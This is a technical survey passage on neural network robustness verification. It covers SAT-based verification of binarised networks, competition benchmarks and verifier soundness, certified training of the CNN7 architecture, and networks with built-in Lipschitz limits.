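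Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, use a neuron with three inputs as an example. Let the activations be 0 or 1, the weights 1, −1 and 1, and the bias −1. The output x₄ is then 1 exactly when

x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1 ≥ 0.

Since "not x₂" has the value 1 − x₂, this is the same as

x₁ + (not x₂) + x₃ ≥ 2.

The neuron counts. Its output is 1 if at least two of the statements x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1 are true. Six clauses express this:

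```
not x₄ or x₁ or not x₂        x₄ or not x₁ or x₂
not x₄ or x₁ or x₃            x₄ or not x₁ or not x₃
not x₄ or not x₂ or x₃        x₄ or x₂ or not x₃
```

If x₄ is 1, the clauses on the left allow at most one of the statements to be false. The clauses on the right force x₄ to be 1 whenever at least two statements are true.

This direct translation does not scale. A 3 × 3 filter over 64 channels has 576 inputs, and with a threshold of 288 the translation would need more than 10¹⁷⁰ clauses. Standard encodings with helper variables reduce this to the order of 576 · 288, or about 166,000 clauses, which is still a lot for one neuron.

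Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, instead changed the solver to handle counting constraints directly. Their solver, MiniSatCS, keeps a running count of each neuron's true and false inputs. If it has set x₄ to 0 and x₁ to 1 in the example, one statement is already true, so the other two must be false. It therefore sets x₂ to 1 and x₃ to 0 without trying the alternatives. When its assignments lead to a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out the combination of values that caused it, much as BICCOS derives cuts from closed cases. Direct counting made verification more than a hundred times faster than with an unmodified solver.

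Jia and Rinard round each pixel to a multiple of a step size so that it can be represented in bits. If a pixel can take the whole-number levels from a to b, b − a bits describe it, and its level is a plus the number of bits set to 1. With a step of 2ε, a pixel's permitted range usually covers only two levels, so one bit is enough.

### Speed and accuracy

Jia and Rinard compared their binarised networks with earlier results for 32-bit networks of the same architecture, which an exact verifier based on mixed integer programming had produced. The larger architecture has four convolutional and three fully connected layers. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits, and the times are averages per image:

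| Dataset and ε | Certified accuracy, binarised | Certified accuracy, 32-bit | Test accuracy, binarised | Test accuracy, 32-bit | Time, binarised | Time, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.7% | 95.6% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 0.11 s | 157 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.6% | 59.6% | 96.4% | 97.5% | 0.12 s | 204 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 30.5% | 41.4% | 47.4% | 61.4% | 0.18 s | 366 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 22.6% | 19.8% | 35.0% | 42.8% | 0.18 s | 422 s |

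Across both architectures, verification was 338 to 2,441 times faster for the binarised networks. These ratios are dated because, on the larger networks, the solver used for the 32-bit results spent more than 80% of its time computing bounds and setting up the problem, which GPU-based tools such as α,β-CROWN do much faster.

The binarised networks have higher certified accuracy in two rows, but timeouts could explain both differences. The 32-bit verifier timed out on 24.1% of the MNIST images at ε = 0.3 and 5.4% of the CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, and images that time out count as not certified. On the smaller architecture, the 32-bit networks had higher certified accuracy in all four settings.

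Much of the verification speed comes from training. Jia and Rinard compared two ways of setting weights to zero in a small MNIST network. Both removed a little over 80% of all weights, but the usual method removed only 16% and 40% of the weights in the two convolutional layers, while theirs removed about 90% in each. The average solving time fell from 756 seconds with the usual method to 0.002 seconds with theirs. A convolutional layer reuses its weights at every position, so each nonzero weight adds an input to many neurons.

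They also penalised high thresholds during training, because a neuron that needs only three true inputs is easier to settle than one that needs 150. On the larger MNIST network at ε = 0.3, the penalty lowered the average threshold from 148 to 2.7 and the solving time from 2,443 seconds to 0.005, which shows that binarisation alone did not make these networks easy to verify. Test accuracy on that network fell from 98.9% to 96.3%. It fell much further on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, from 53.9% to 35.2%.

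Exact verification also shows how much attacks can overestimate robustness. The sign function has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so both training and attacks have to use a substitute gradient. With a common substitute, a CIFAR-10 network classified 22.8% of test images correctly under attack at 8/255, but exact verification showed that only 11.1% were robust. A better substitute, together with training on counterexamples from the verifier, narrowed the gap, with 26.4% correct under attack and 22.6% verified as robust.

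Yang and colleagues later built counting constraints into a more modern solver and tested it on 960 questions about whether a network is robust when a limited number of input bits flip. The solver settled all 125 questions in which the network is robust. Their tools can also estimate how many counterexamples exist. The tools add random constraints, each of which removes about half of the remaining counterexamples, until few enough are left to list. If five remain after 20 constraints, the total is about 5 · 2²⁰, or 5.2 million. Unlike random sampling, this method can find extremely rare counterexamples. However, SAT-based methods have so far handled networks with thousands of neurons, far fewer than the millions in an ordinary image classifier.

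### The traffic-sign benchmark

Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara proposed a competition benchmark with larger binarised networks. Its three networks sort photographs of German road signs into 43 classes. They have between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters, take images of 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 pixels, and classify between 81.5% and 96.5% of test images correctly. Two keep real-valued batch normalisation. The 45 instances combine three images per network with five radii (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15), apparently in brightness steps out of 255. Each instance has a time limit of eight minutes.

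α,β-CROWN was the only tool to score in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues credit it with 43 counterexamples and no proofs.

The proofs are missing mainly because the networks are fragile. Because 43 of the properties are false, even a perfect verifier could have proved at most two. Each of the nine images has one instance at the smallest radius, and only two instances remained open across all radii, so at least seven of the images can be misclassified when each pixel value changes by at most one brightness step. The benchmark's description mentions no robust training, which Jia and Rinard's MNIST results suggest can make binarised networks much less fragile.

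The other tools' results do suggest that those verifiers are weak. PyRAT's developers entered it in every benchmark, but it recorded no result on this one, even though counterexamples were plentiful. Because so few of the properties could be true, the benchmark gives almost no evidence about whether α,β-CROWN can prove robustness for a binarised network of this size. The benchmark moved to the regular track in 2026, where Ladner and colleagues again list 45 instances.

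### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

A sign function can turn a tiny rounding error into a switch between −1 and 1. For example, (10⁸ − 1) − 10⁸ and (10⁸ − 10⁸) − 1 both equal −1 over the real numbers. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart, so 10⁸ − 1 rounds to 10⁸ and the first expression gives 0, which the sign function maps to 1. The second still gives −1, which it maps to −1. Fast convolution routines add numbers in different orders on different hardware, so the same trained network can compute slightly different functions on different machines.

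Integer networks differ more from their originals. Suppose the difference between the correct class's score and another's is 0.6a − 0.5b, with a = b = 1. The difference is 0.1, so the correct class scores higher. Rounding the weights to the nearest quarter gives 0.5a − 0.5b = 0, a tie. A proof for the original network therefore establishes little about its 8-bit version, which needs its own proof. Verifying such quantised networks is PSPACE-hard in general, and so probably harder than verifying ReLU networks, which is NP-complete.

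A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers state that their tool is sound in floating-point arithmetic on a CPU. The program that runs the network may still round differently from the verifier's model of it, but a wide enough margin can allow for this. If the proof shows that the correct class leads by at least 0.01, and rounding can change that lead by at most 0.001, the result also holds for the program. Without such a margin, an attacker can exploit the mismatch in rounding. Jia and Rinard point to adversarial examples for networks that an exact verifier had declared robust.

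The most direct solution is to verify the program itself. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight general software verifiers on 912 C programs with known answers. The programs range from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. One program computes SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases in exact arithmetic as x grows, but can decrease in 32-bit arithmetic. The result is 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286.

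On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and none for the rest, so more than a fifth of their answers were wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Manino and colleagues also supplied explicit code for mathematical functions such as tanh, because the tools do not fully support the standard library, but this helped little. Software verifiers therefore cannot yet replace bound propagation on networks of useful size.

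### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

The organisers scored the 2025 competition both with and without a small tolerance because some counterexamples violated a property on the tool's machine but not on the scoring machine. The organisers had not noticed this in earlier years.

If the scoring program allows a small tolerance on the constraints, a property that holds exactly may have a counterexample within that tolerance, and two tools with opposite answers can both be right. The zero-tolerance rule of 2026 prevents this, although a tool still keeps its points if its counterexample violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed reference program makes such borderline cases reproducible, but that the verdict still depends on the implementation.

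### Hidden counterexamples in SoundnessBench

Verifiers can also be wrong because of ordinary programming errors, which go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for such errors with networks trained to misclassify chosen inputs while classifying most other inputs correctly and robustly. Attacks usually miss these planted counterexamples, so the verifier has to start its proof procedure, and any proof it reports is false. With 206 planted counterexamples, the benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou.

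The competition adopted a version of it in 2025. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50 instances. NeuralSAT found 30 counterexamples and claimed 12 proofs, and CORA claimed 18 proofs and found no counterexamples. With the small tolerance, the two tools' 30 claimed proofs all counted as wrong. With zero tolerance they all earned points, even though every property is false according to the benchmark's description. The counterexamples that contradict them may therefore lie within rounding error of the boundary. α,β-CROWN's perfect score is less impressive because its own developers proposed the benchmark and knew that every property was false.

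### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but checking a claim that none exists is harder. SAT solvers have long addressed this by writing a step-by-step proof for a separate, simpler program to check. Yang and colleagues extended this approach to counting constraints and proved their checker correct down to its machine code. It confirmed 124 of the 125 proofs within the time limit, while the best alternative confirmed 77. The work also uncovered a bug that conventional testing would probably have missed, in which their solver sometimes failed to update its counts correctly.

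Such proofs are harder to produce for ReLU networks. The verifier Marabou can record its case splits as a tree, but the tree grows with the number of splits. Elboher, Isac and colleagues add in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) that recording a proof uses a lot of memory and forces the verifier to switch off some optimisations. They propose merging neurons with similar bounds into a smaller network, proving the property there, and then proving that the smaller network's outputs enclose those of the original. The paper does not yet measure how much this saves.

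*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to check bounds computed by tools such as CROWN. Lean contains a precise definition of the network, including the rules of 32-bit arithmetic, so the bounds refer to that same network. This also addresses errors in exporting a network to the file format that verifiers read. For example, if the exported file pads image borders differently from the original program, a correct proof applies to the wrong network. Lean has not verified the GPU routines that do the fast computation. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof for every "unsat" answer.

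## CNN7: small networks trained so that proofs succeed

Jia and Rinard could verify their binarised networks quickly largely because of how they had trained them. The same approach works for ordinary ReLU networks. In certified training, the loss includes bounds of the kind a verifier computes, so proofs about the finished network tend to succeed. Most of this research uses one small architecture, CNN7, and much of the evidence on how architecture affects provable accuracy comes from varying its width and depth.

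### Seven layers and 230,000 ReLUs

CNN7 has five convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers. In the usual version for CIFAR-10, all the filters are 3 × 3. The first two convolutions have 64 channels and keep the 32 × 32 grid. The third halves the grid's width and height and doubles the channels to 128, and the last two change neither the grid nor the number of channels. The first fully connected layer has 512 neurons, and the second produces the ten class scores. Batch normalisation comes after every layer except the last. The network has no pooling or skip connections.

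With these layer sizes, CNN7 has about 230,000 ReLUs and 17.2 million parameters, 98% of which are in the first fully connected layer. A ResNet-18 for images of the same size has more than twice as many ReLUs, and VGG-16 has 59 times as many.

### Training on interval bounds

Let m_j be the margin f_c(x) − f_j(x) by which the correct class leads wrong class j. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss,

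ln(1 + Σ e^(−m_j)),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. The loss is close to 0 when all the margins are large.

Training for robustness would ideally minimise the worst-case loss, the highest loss on any permitted image. Computing it exactly is as hard as verification, so training methods approximate it. Adversarial training runs an attack and uses the loss on the image it finds, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Interval training passes the whole input box through the network, computes a lower bound on each margin and calculates the loss from these bounds, so the result is never below the worst case.

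Suppose there are two wrong classes. An attack finds an image with margins 2 and 1, while the interval bounds on the margins are −1 and −2. The attack gives a loss of 0.41 and the intervals give 2.41, so the worst-case loss lies between them. If training raises both interval bounds above 0, the intervals alone prove that the network is robust on this image.

At the start of training, the bounds are far too loose to be useful. An untrained CNN7 widens intervals by a factor of roughly 300 million, by the random-weight estimate used for VGG-16. Training therefore begins with ε = 0 and raises it gradually. The first version of the method, from 2018, took hundreds of passes over the data to do this. In 2021 Zhouxing Shi and colleagues shortened the process with smaller initial weights, an extra penalty and batch normalisation. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*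 (De Palma, 2026) uses a typical schedule for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. Its 160 passes begin with one of ordinary training and include 80 that raise ε to its final value.

The interval loss also makes neurons stable. Take a neuron whose input lies in [−1, 3] and whose output therefore lies in [0, 3]. Training can reduce the loss by narrowing this output interval. Smaller weights might narrow the input to [0.5, 1.5], which makes the neuron always active. A lower bias might instead shift the input to [−5, −1], so that the neuron always outputs 0 and passes on no uncertainty. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, reported that about 1% of neurons in such networks are unstable, which would be 2,300 neurons in CNN7. *CTBENCH* (2024), a comparison of training methods under equal conditions, found that certified training also leaves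 fewer neurons active. Too many inactive neurons waste capacity, and batch normalisation counteracts this by recentring each neuron's inputs.

### Mixing intervals with attacks

Interval training alone gives networks that are easy to verify but inaccurate, so the leading methods combine it with adversarial training. The combined training loss may fall below the worst-case loss, but the certified accuracies remain sound because a verifier such as α,β-CROWN proves each result after training.

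SABR, published by Mark Müller and colleagues, computes interval bounds for only a small part of the permitted box. It runs an attack, moves the resulting image x′ slightly towards the original if necessary, and uses the interval loss for the smaller box

‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ λε.

This is interval training when λ = 1 and adversarial training when λ = 0. De Palma's experiments use λ = 0.01 for ε = 2/255, so the small box extends only 0.02 brightness steps in each direction. For ε = 8/255 they use λ = 0.7.

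MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses:

(1 − α) · attack loss + α · interval loss.

With α = 0.1, the example above gives 0.9 · 0.41 + 0.1 · 2.41 = 0.61. The related method CC-IBP averages the margins instead, which gives 1.7 and 0.7, and then computes a loss of 0.52 from them. In De Palma's experiments with MTL-IBP, α is 0.004 at ε = 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. A weight of 0.004 can still have an effect, probably because the interval loss is much larger than the attack loss.

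Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, a second CNN7 that has had only adversarial training. The teacher is more accurate than the network being trained (the student), but verifiers can prove little about it. De Palma's CC-Dist adds a penalty to CC-IBP for differences between the last hidden layers of student and teacher. AD-CERT, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) introduced in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, minimises

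(1 − α) · KL(teacher on x₀, student on x′) + α · interval loss,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's class probabilities on the attacked image are from the teacher's on the original. Melis and colleagues point out that the attack loss in MTL-IBP always rewards larger margins, while a teacher sets a finite target. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 90% and another class 5%, the student's target margin is ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. This may help because larger margins usually require larger weights, which also widen the intervals.

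### The best results so far

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned several older methods again with an automated search. The table combines their results for interval training, SABR and MTL-IBP with the published results for the newer methods. All the networks are versions of CNN7:

| Dataset and ε | Method | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
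|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 65.08% | 79.21% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 64.60% | 81.55% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 64.11% | 81.96% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Intervals only | 55.99% | 69.18% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 35.84% | 53.69% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 35.52% | 55.13% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Intervals only | 35.35% | 50.98% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 30.67% | 39.75% |
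| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 28.19% | 40.06% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 27.88% | 43.78% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Intervals only | 21.60% | 32.12% |

For comparison, a 110-layer ResNet with ordinary training reached 93.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2015. Networks trained to be provable at 2/255 are 12 to 14 points less accurate than that, and those trained for 8/255 misclassify almost half of the unaltered test images. On TinyImageNet, De Palma's 18-layer residual network reached 50.9% with adversarial training, and ordinary training would probably give a higher figure.

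Progress has nearly stopped at ε = 8/255. Interval training reached 34.97% certified accuracy in 2021, and later methods have added less than one point. The highest certified accuracy at this radius is 40.39%, achieved by SortNet, which is not a ReLU network and has a built-in limit on its sensitivity.

Small differences in the table mean little. De Palma trained CC-Dist six times at 2/255, and its certified accuracy averaged 64.43%, with a margin of error of 0.24 points. Settings can matter more than the choice of method. When Melis and colleagues ran CC-Dist with the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, it certified 59.80% instead of 64.60%. The researchers also tuned these methods on the test images, which inflates the results. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. Accuracy on the test set was lower, though the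 smaller training set may explain part of the drop.

Verification takes much of the computing time in these experiments. Checking the best MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took Kaulen and colleagues 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours without changing which settings performed best.

### Experiments with width, depth and skip connections

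Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with interval training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The share of training images that intervals alone could certify peaked at seven layers and then fell. The decline appears on the training images, so overfitting cannot explain it.

As networks widened from half to 16 times the usual width, the certified share of the training images kept rising, but by less and less. On test images, doubling the width of CNN7 raised SABR's certified accuracy from 62.84% to 63.28% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and from 21.21% to 21.36% on TinyImageNet. With interval training at 8/255, doubling the width lowered certified accuracy from 34.17% to 33.98%.

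In a preliminary test, Kaulen and colleagues compared five-, seven- and nine-layer networks, including narrow and wide versions of CNN7. For each training method, they looked for networks that no other network beat on both certified and ordinary accuracy. The wide CNN7 did well throughout. More than half of the unbeaten networks for SABR were standard CNN7s, and two methods had a five-layer network among theirs. Kaulen and colleagues mention no unbeaten nine-layer network. The verifier had only 300 seconds per image, which may have favoured the smaller networks.

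There is less evidence on skip connections. De Palma trained an 18-layer residual network with CC-Dist for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Its ordinary accuracy was 74.01%, more than seven points below CNN7's. Its certified accuracy was 53.63%, but this cannot be compared with CNN7's because the verifier used CROWN without branching. The residual network is also much deeper than CNN7, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the skip connections. With adversarial training on TinyImageNet, the residual network was more accurate than CNN7, at 50.90% compared with 47.18%. The larger architecture can therefore learn more, but this did not lead to higher accuracy under certified training.

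Batch normalisation has become standard since 2021. De Palma uses it in every CNN7, so these newer experiments do not measure how much it contributes.

### Why extra depth has helped so little

Loose bounds are part of the explanation. Mao and colleagues define tightness as the true half-width of an output divided by the half-width that intervals give, so a value of 1 means that the intervals are exact. For two linear layers with random weights and d neurons between them, tightness is about

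√(π/(2d)),

or 0.056 for d = 500. Making the middle layer four times as wide halves this to 0.028. Going from two layers to four, with 500 neurons in each hidden layer, lowers it to 0.003 or less. Tightness falls exponentially with depth but only with the square root of width, so interval training has much more looseness to remove from a deep network than from a wide one.

For years, training with tighter bounds seemed to work worse than training with looser ones, suggesting that looseness was not the whole problem. Researchers concluded that tighter bounds create a harder optimisation problem. CROWN's rule for choosing slopes shows how this can happen. For y = −ReLU(x), with x between −1 and u, the upper bound on y jumps from 0 to 1 as u rises past 1. A tiny change in the weights can cause such a jump, and gradient-based training works poorly when the bounds jump. Interval bounds, by contrast,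 change continuously with the weights.

The retuned results weaken this argument at small radii. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the output. Kaulen and colleagues found settings that let it certify 60.94% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, five percentage points more than intervals alone. At 8/255 it certified 34.41%, about one point less than intervals alone. Tighter bounds may still be harder to train with at large radii, but poor tuning had exaggerated the problem.

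Another explanation is that interval training restricts the weights too much. Intervals are exact for two linear layers only if, for each pair of input and output, all the paths through the hidden neurons contribute with the same sign. The pair x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ from the VGG-16 example violates this condition. If no weight is zero, a combined matrix with ten inputs and ten outputs has 100 signs, and choosing 19 of them determines the rest. The restriction becomes stricter as the network gets deeper, because more paths must have the same sign.

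Mao and colleagues measured this effect on a four-layer CNN for CIFAR-10. COLT, an older method, trains without interval bounds by attacking sets of hidden values. Its accuracies come from earlier work:

| Training and ε | Tightness | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 0.001 | not reported | 81.2% |
| COLT, 2/255 | 0.009 | 60.7% | 78.4% |
| SABR, 2/255 | 0.182 | 57.7% | 75.6% |
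| Intervals only, 2/255 | 0.803 | 51.3% | 63.0% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 0.007 | not reported | 69.3% |
| COLT, 8/255 | 0.057 | 26.7% | 51.7% |
| SABR, 8/255 | 0.950 | 31.2% | 48.2% |
| Intervals only, 8/255 | 0.977 | 31.0% | 42.2% |

At 2/255, tight intervals reduce both kinds of accuracy. COLT's network has intervals about a hundred times too wide, yet a stronger verifier can certify more images for it than for networks trained with any other method in the table. Too much restriction is therefore the best-supported explanation at small radii. At 8/255, the networks with tight intervals have higher certified accuracy, so the restriction seems to be needed there.

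Networks that intervals can verify may be limited in what they can represent. Baader and colleagues showed in 2020 that such networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, although they may have to be very large. But Mirman and colleagues showed in 2022 that intervals cannot analyse some functions precisely, whichever network computes them. These limits do not directly apply to networks trained with SABR or MTL-IBP at small radii, because the final proofs do not rely on intervals alone.

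Width affects what interval-provable networks can represent in practice. Suppose a linear network compresses many inputs into k numbers and then reconstructs them. If the inputs vary in only k directions, it reconstructs every input exactly. But Mao and colleagues show that, for typical directions, intervals grow by a factor of about 2k/π, or 64 for k = 100. Even the smallest box around the true outputs grows by a factor of about 8. Narrow layers therefore loosen the bounds used in interval training, which suggests that the bottlenecks in ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 would suit it poorly.

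### Training or architecture?

Researchers have not settled whether training or architecture is the main source of verification difficulty. The strongest evidence for training comes from comparisons that keep the architecture fixed. De Palma ran the same verifier on two CNN7 networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a student trained with CC-Dist and its adversarially trained teacher. On the first 500 test images, certified accuracy was 64.4% for the student and 1.2% for the teacher. The teacher was probably not much less robust, since it withstood a strong set of attacks on 73.3% of all test images, compared with 70.7% for the student. The two networks have the same layers and number of ReLUs, so only the weights can account for the difference in certified accuracy.

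The gap is sometimes smaller. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, the teacher had a certified accuracy of 17.4% on the first 500 images, compared with 32.6% for the student. The small radius probably helped narrow the gap, as did a strong penalty on large weights during the teacher's training.

The evidence that architecture matters comes from comparing networks that all get certified training. Accuracy then peaks at seven layers, and a residual network that does better under adversarial training falls behind. At 8/255, several years of new training methods for ReLU networks raised certified accuracy by less than a point, while SortNet, which uses a different architecture, is 4.5 points ahead of the best ReLU network. But at smaller radii SortNet is well below the best CNN7 networks, certifying 56.94% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 18.18% on TinyImageNet.

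For a network as small as CNN7, training largely determines whether proofs succeed, and architecture limits how accurate a provable network can be. It is less clear whether the limit on depth would remain with better training. The experiment with 3 to 13 layers used plain interval training, which restricts deep networks most. The test by Kaulen and colleagues included SABR and MTL-IBP, but it stopped at nine layers and covered only the smaller CIFAR-10 radius.

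## Networks with a built-in limit on sensitivity

Even after certified training, CNN7 needs a verifier to prove that it is robust on each image. Other networks have a known limit, called a Lipschitz constant, on how fast their scores can change, so a proof takes one run of the network and a division. Designers can build this limit into every layer or create it by averaging a network's answers over random noise, which is called randomised smoothing. Neither approach needs bound propagation or branch and bound, and both work on ImageNet. However, they mainly certify robustness in Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

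### From a margin to a radius

Suppose a network that maps pixels to class scores has Lipschitz constant 1. If an attacker moves the image by a distance r, the list of scores also moves by at most r. Let the correct class's score fall by a and another class's score rise by b. Then a² + b² ≤ r², and the margin between the two classes shrinks by a + b. This sum is largest when a = b = r/√2, so the margin shrinks by at most √2·r. If the top two scores differ by m, the predicted class cannot change within the radius

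m/√2.

For a network with Lipschitz constant L, the radius is m/(L√2), as Brau, Piras and colleagues explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on such networks.

A margin of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.354. The usual test radius is 36/255, or 0.141, which needs a margin of 0.2. Within that radius, an attacker can change one pixel value by 36 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.65 steps each. The box with ε = 2/255 allows every value to change by up to two steps. Neither set contains the other, so certified accuracies for the two are not directly comparable.

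*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, also gives the result for other distances. If distance means the largest change to any single value, a and b can both equal r, and the radius becomes m/2. SortNet limits its sensitivity as measured by this distance.

### Why the product of layer constants is loose

The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. ReLU has constant 1. Computing this bound therefore takes little work, and the same value holds for every image.

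For an ordinary network, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is far larger than the network's true constant, because successive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. Suppose one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next halves x₁ and doubles x₂. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 2 · 2 = 4. For eight such pairs, the product is 65,536, and the certified radius is too small by the same factor.

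Ordinary networks really are sensitive, so a better estimate would not solve the whole problem. Brau and colleagues compared two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with Lipschitz constant 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

### Orthogonal convolutions

Dividing a weight matrix by its largest singular value reduces its Lipschitz constant to 1 but also shrinks the other directions. The layer that doubles x₁ and halves x₂ then preserves x₁ and quarters x₂. After ten such layers, x₂ is about a million times smaller, and the scores barely respond to it. An orthogonal matrix avoids this because all its singular values are 1, so it preserves every length. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the product bound is exact for the linear layers.

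Ordinary gradient descent does not keep a matrix orthogonal. An early remedy added a penalty for the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix I, which brings W close to orthogonal without guaranteeing it. Most later methods compute an orthogonal matrix from unrestricted parameters θ. The matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, for example, is always orthogonal, and in two dimensions it is a rotation. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) introduced BRONet, which uses

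I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ.

This is a reflection. If θ is the single column (1, 1), it maps (3, 1) to (−1, −3), which has the same length.

Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal because they reuse their weights. The one-dimensional filter (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, but it stretches an input of all 1s by a factor of 1.4 and shrinks an input that alternates between 1 and −1 to 0.2 of its size. The stretching depends on the frequency of the input, and a Fourier transform separates the frequencies. If a convolution has C channels and wraps around at the borders, the transform gives a separate C × C matrix for each frequency. The convolution preserves length if all these matrices do.

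BRONet and two earlier designs, Cayley and LOT, adjust the matrices one frequency at a time, so every layer needs a Fourier transform and its inverse, even after training. BCOP and AOL work on the filter itself. BCOP builds it from small orthogonal pieces, while AOL rescales it so that its Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1, though this may shrink the signal in some directions. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) extends BCOP to convolutions that skip positions, treat groups of channels separately or enlarge the grid.

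The depthwise convolutions of MobileNet and ConvNeXt lose nearly all their flexibility under this constraint. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) prove in *LipNeXt* that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around borders preserves all lengths only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the channel and, if the weight is −1, reverse its sign.

### Sorting instead of ReLU

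ReLU never stretches distances, but it can shrink them. It turns (3, −4), which has length 5, into (3, 0), which has length 3. GroupSort sorts the values within small groups. With groups of two, it turns (−4, 3) into (3, −4). Sorting only reorders the values, so the length stays the same, and gradients also keep their length as they pass back through it. The function is still nonlinear because which values it swaps depends on the input.

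The absolute value |x| illustrates the advantage of sorting over ReLU. A first layer turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2), which preserves its length. Sorting gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and a second layer with weights (1/√2, −1/√2) returns exactly |x|. If ReLU replaces sorting, one of the two values becomes |x|/√2 and the other becomes 0. Output weights of (1/√2, 1/√2) then return only |x|/2. Recovering |x| takes weights of √2 each, which give the layer a Lipschitz constant of 2.

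### Residual blocks within the limit

A skip connection can double the Lipschitz constant. If F has constant 1, x + F(x) can have constant 2, and a stack of 50 such blocks can reach 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵. LiResNet, from *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), moves the activation function outside the block. The block then computes x + Wx, which is linear, so its constant is the largest singular value of I + W, which accounts for any cancellation between x and Wx. The training procedure estimates each block's constant and penalises a large product of these constants.

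A second design, CPL, keeps the activation inside the block:

x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b),

where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W. With one input and one neuron, the slope is 1 when the neuron is inactive and 1 − 2 = −1 when it is active. With many neurons, the block likewise stretches no direction by more than a factor of 1.

Even with ReLU activations, such residual networks can approximate any single-output function with Lipschitz constant 1. Brau and colleagues know of no corresponding result for several outputs, which classifiers with many classes need. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, and they also know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

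### Training for larger margins

Once the Lipschitz constant is fixed, the certified radius depends only on the margin. One suitable training loss is √2·ε − m when the margin m is below √2·ε, and zero otherwise. LiResNet's loss, EMMA, adjusts the required margin to the strongest competing class for each image. BRONet's loss gives less weight to images whose margins are already large.

More training data also helps. Brau and colleagues report that adding images made by diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise, raised certified accuracy by up to eight percentage points. On CIFAR-10, doubling the training set added about 5%.

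### LiResNet, BRONet and LipNeXt

LiResNet brought deterministic certificates to ImageNet in 2023. Until then, most networks of this kind resembled a small VGG, with at most 32 million parameters. LipNeXt has since reached two billion parameters, partly because it doesn't use ordinary convolutions. Each of its blocks multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them by one position (a sixteenth in each of four directions), and reverses the multiplication. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Without the shifts, ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%, because the blocks could no longer combine neighbouring positions.

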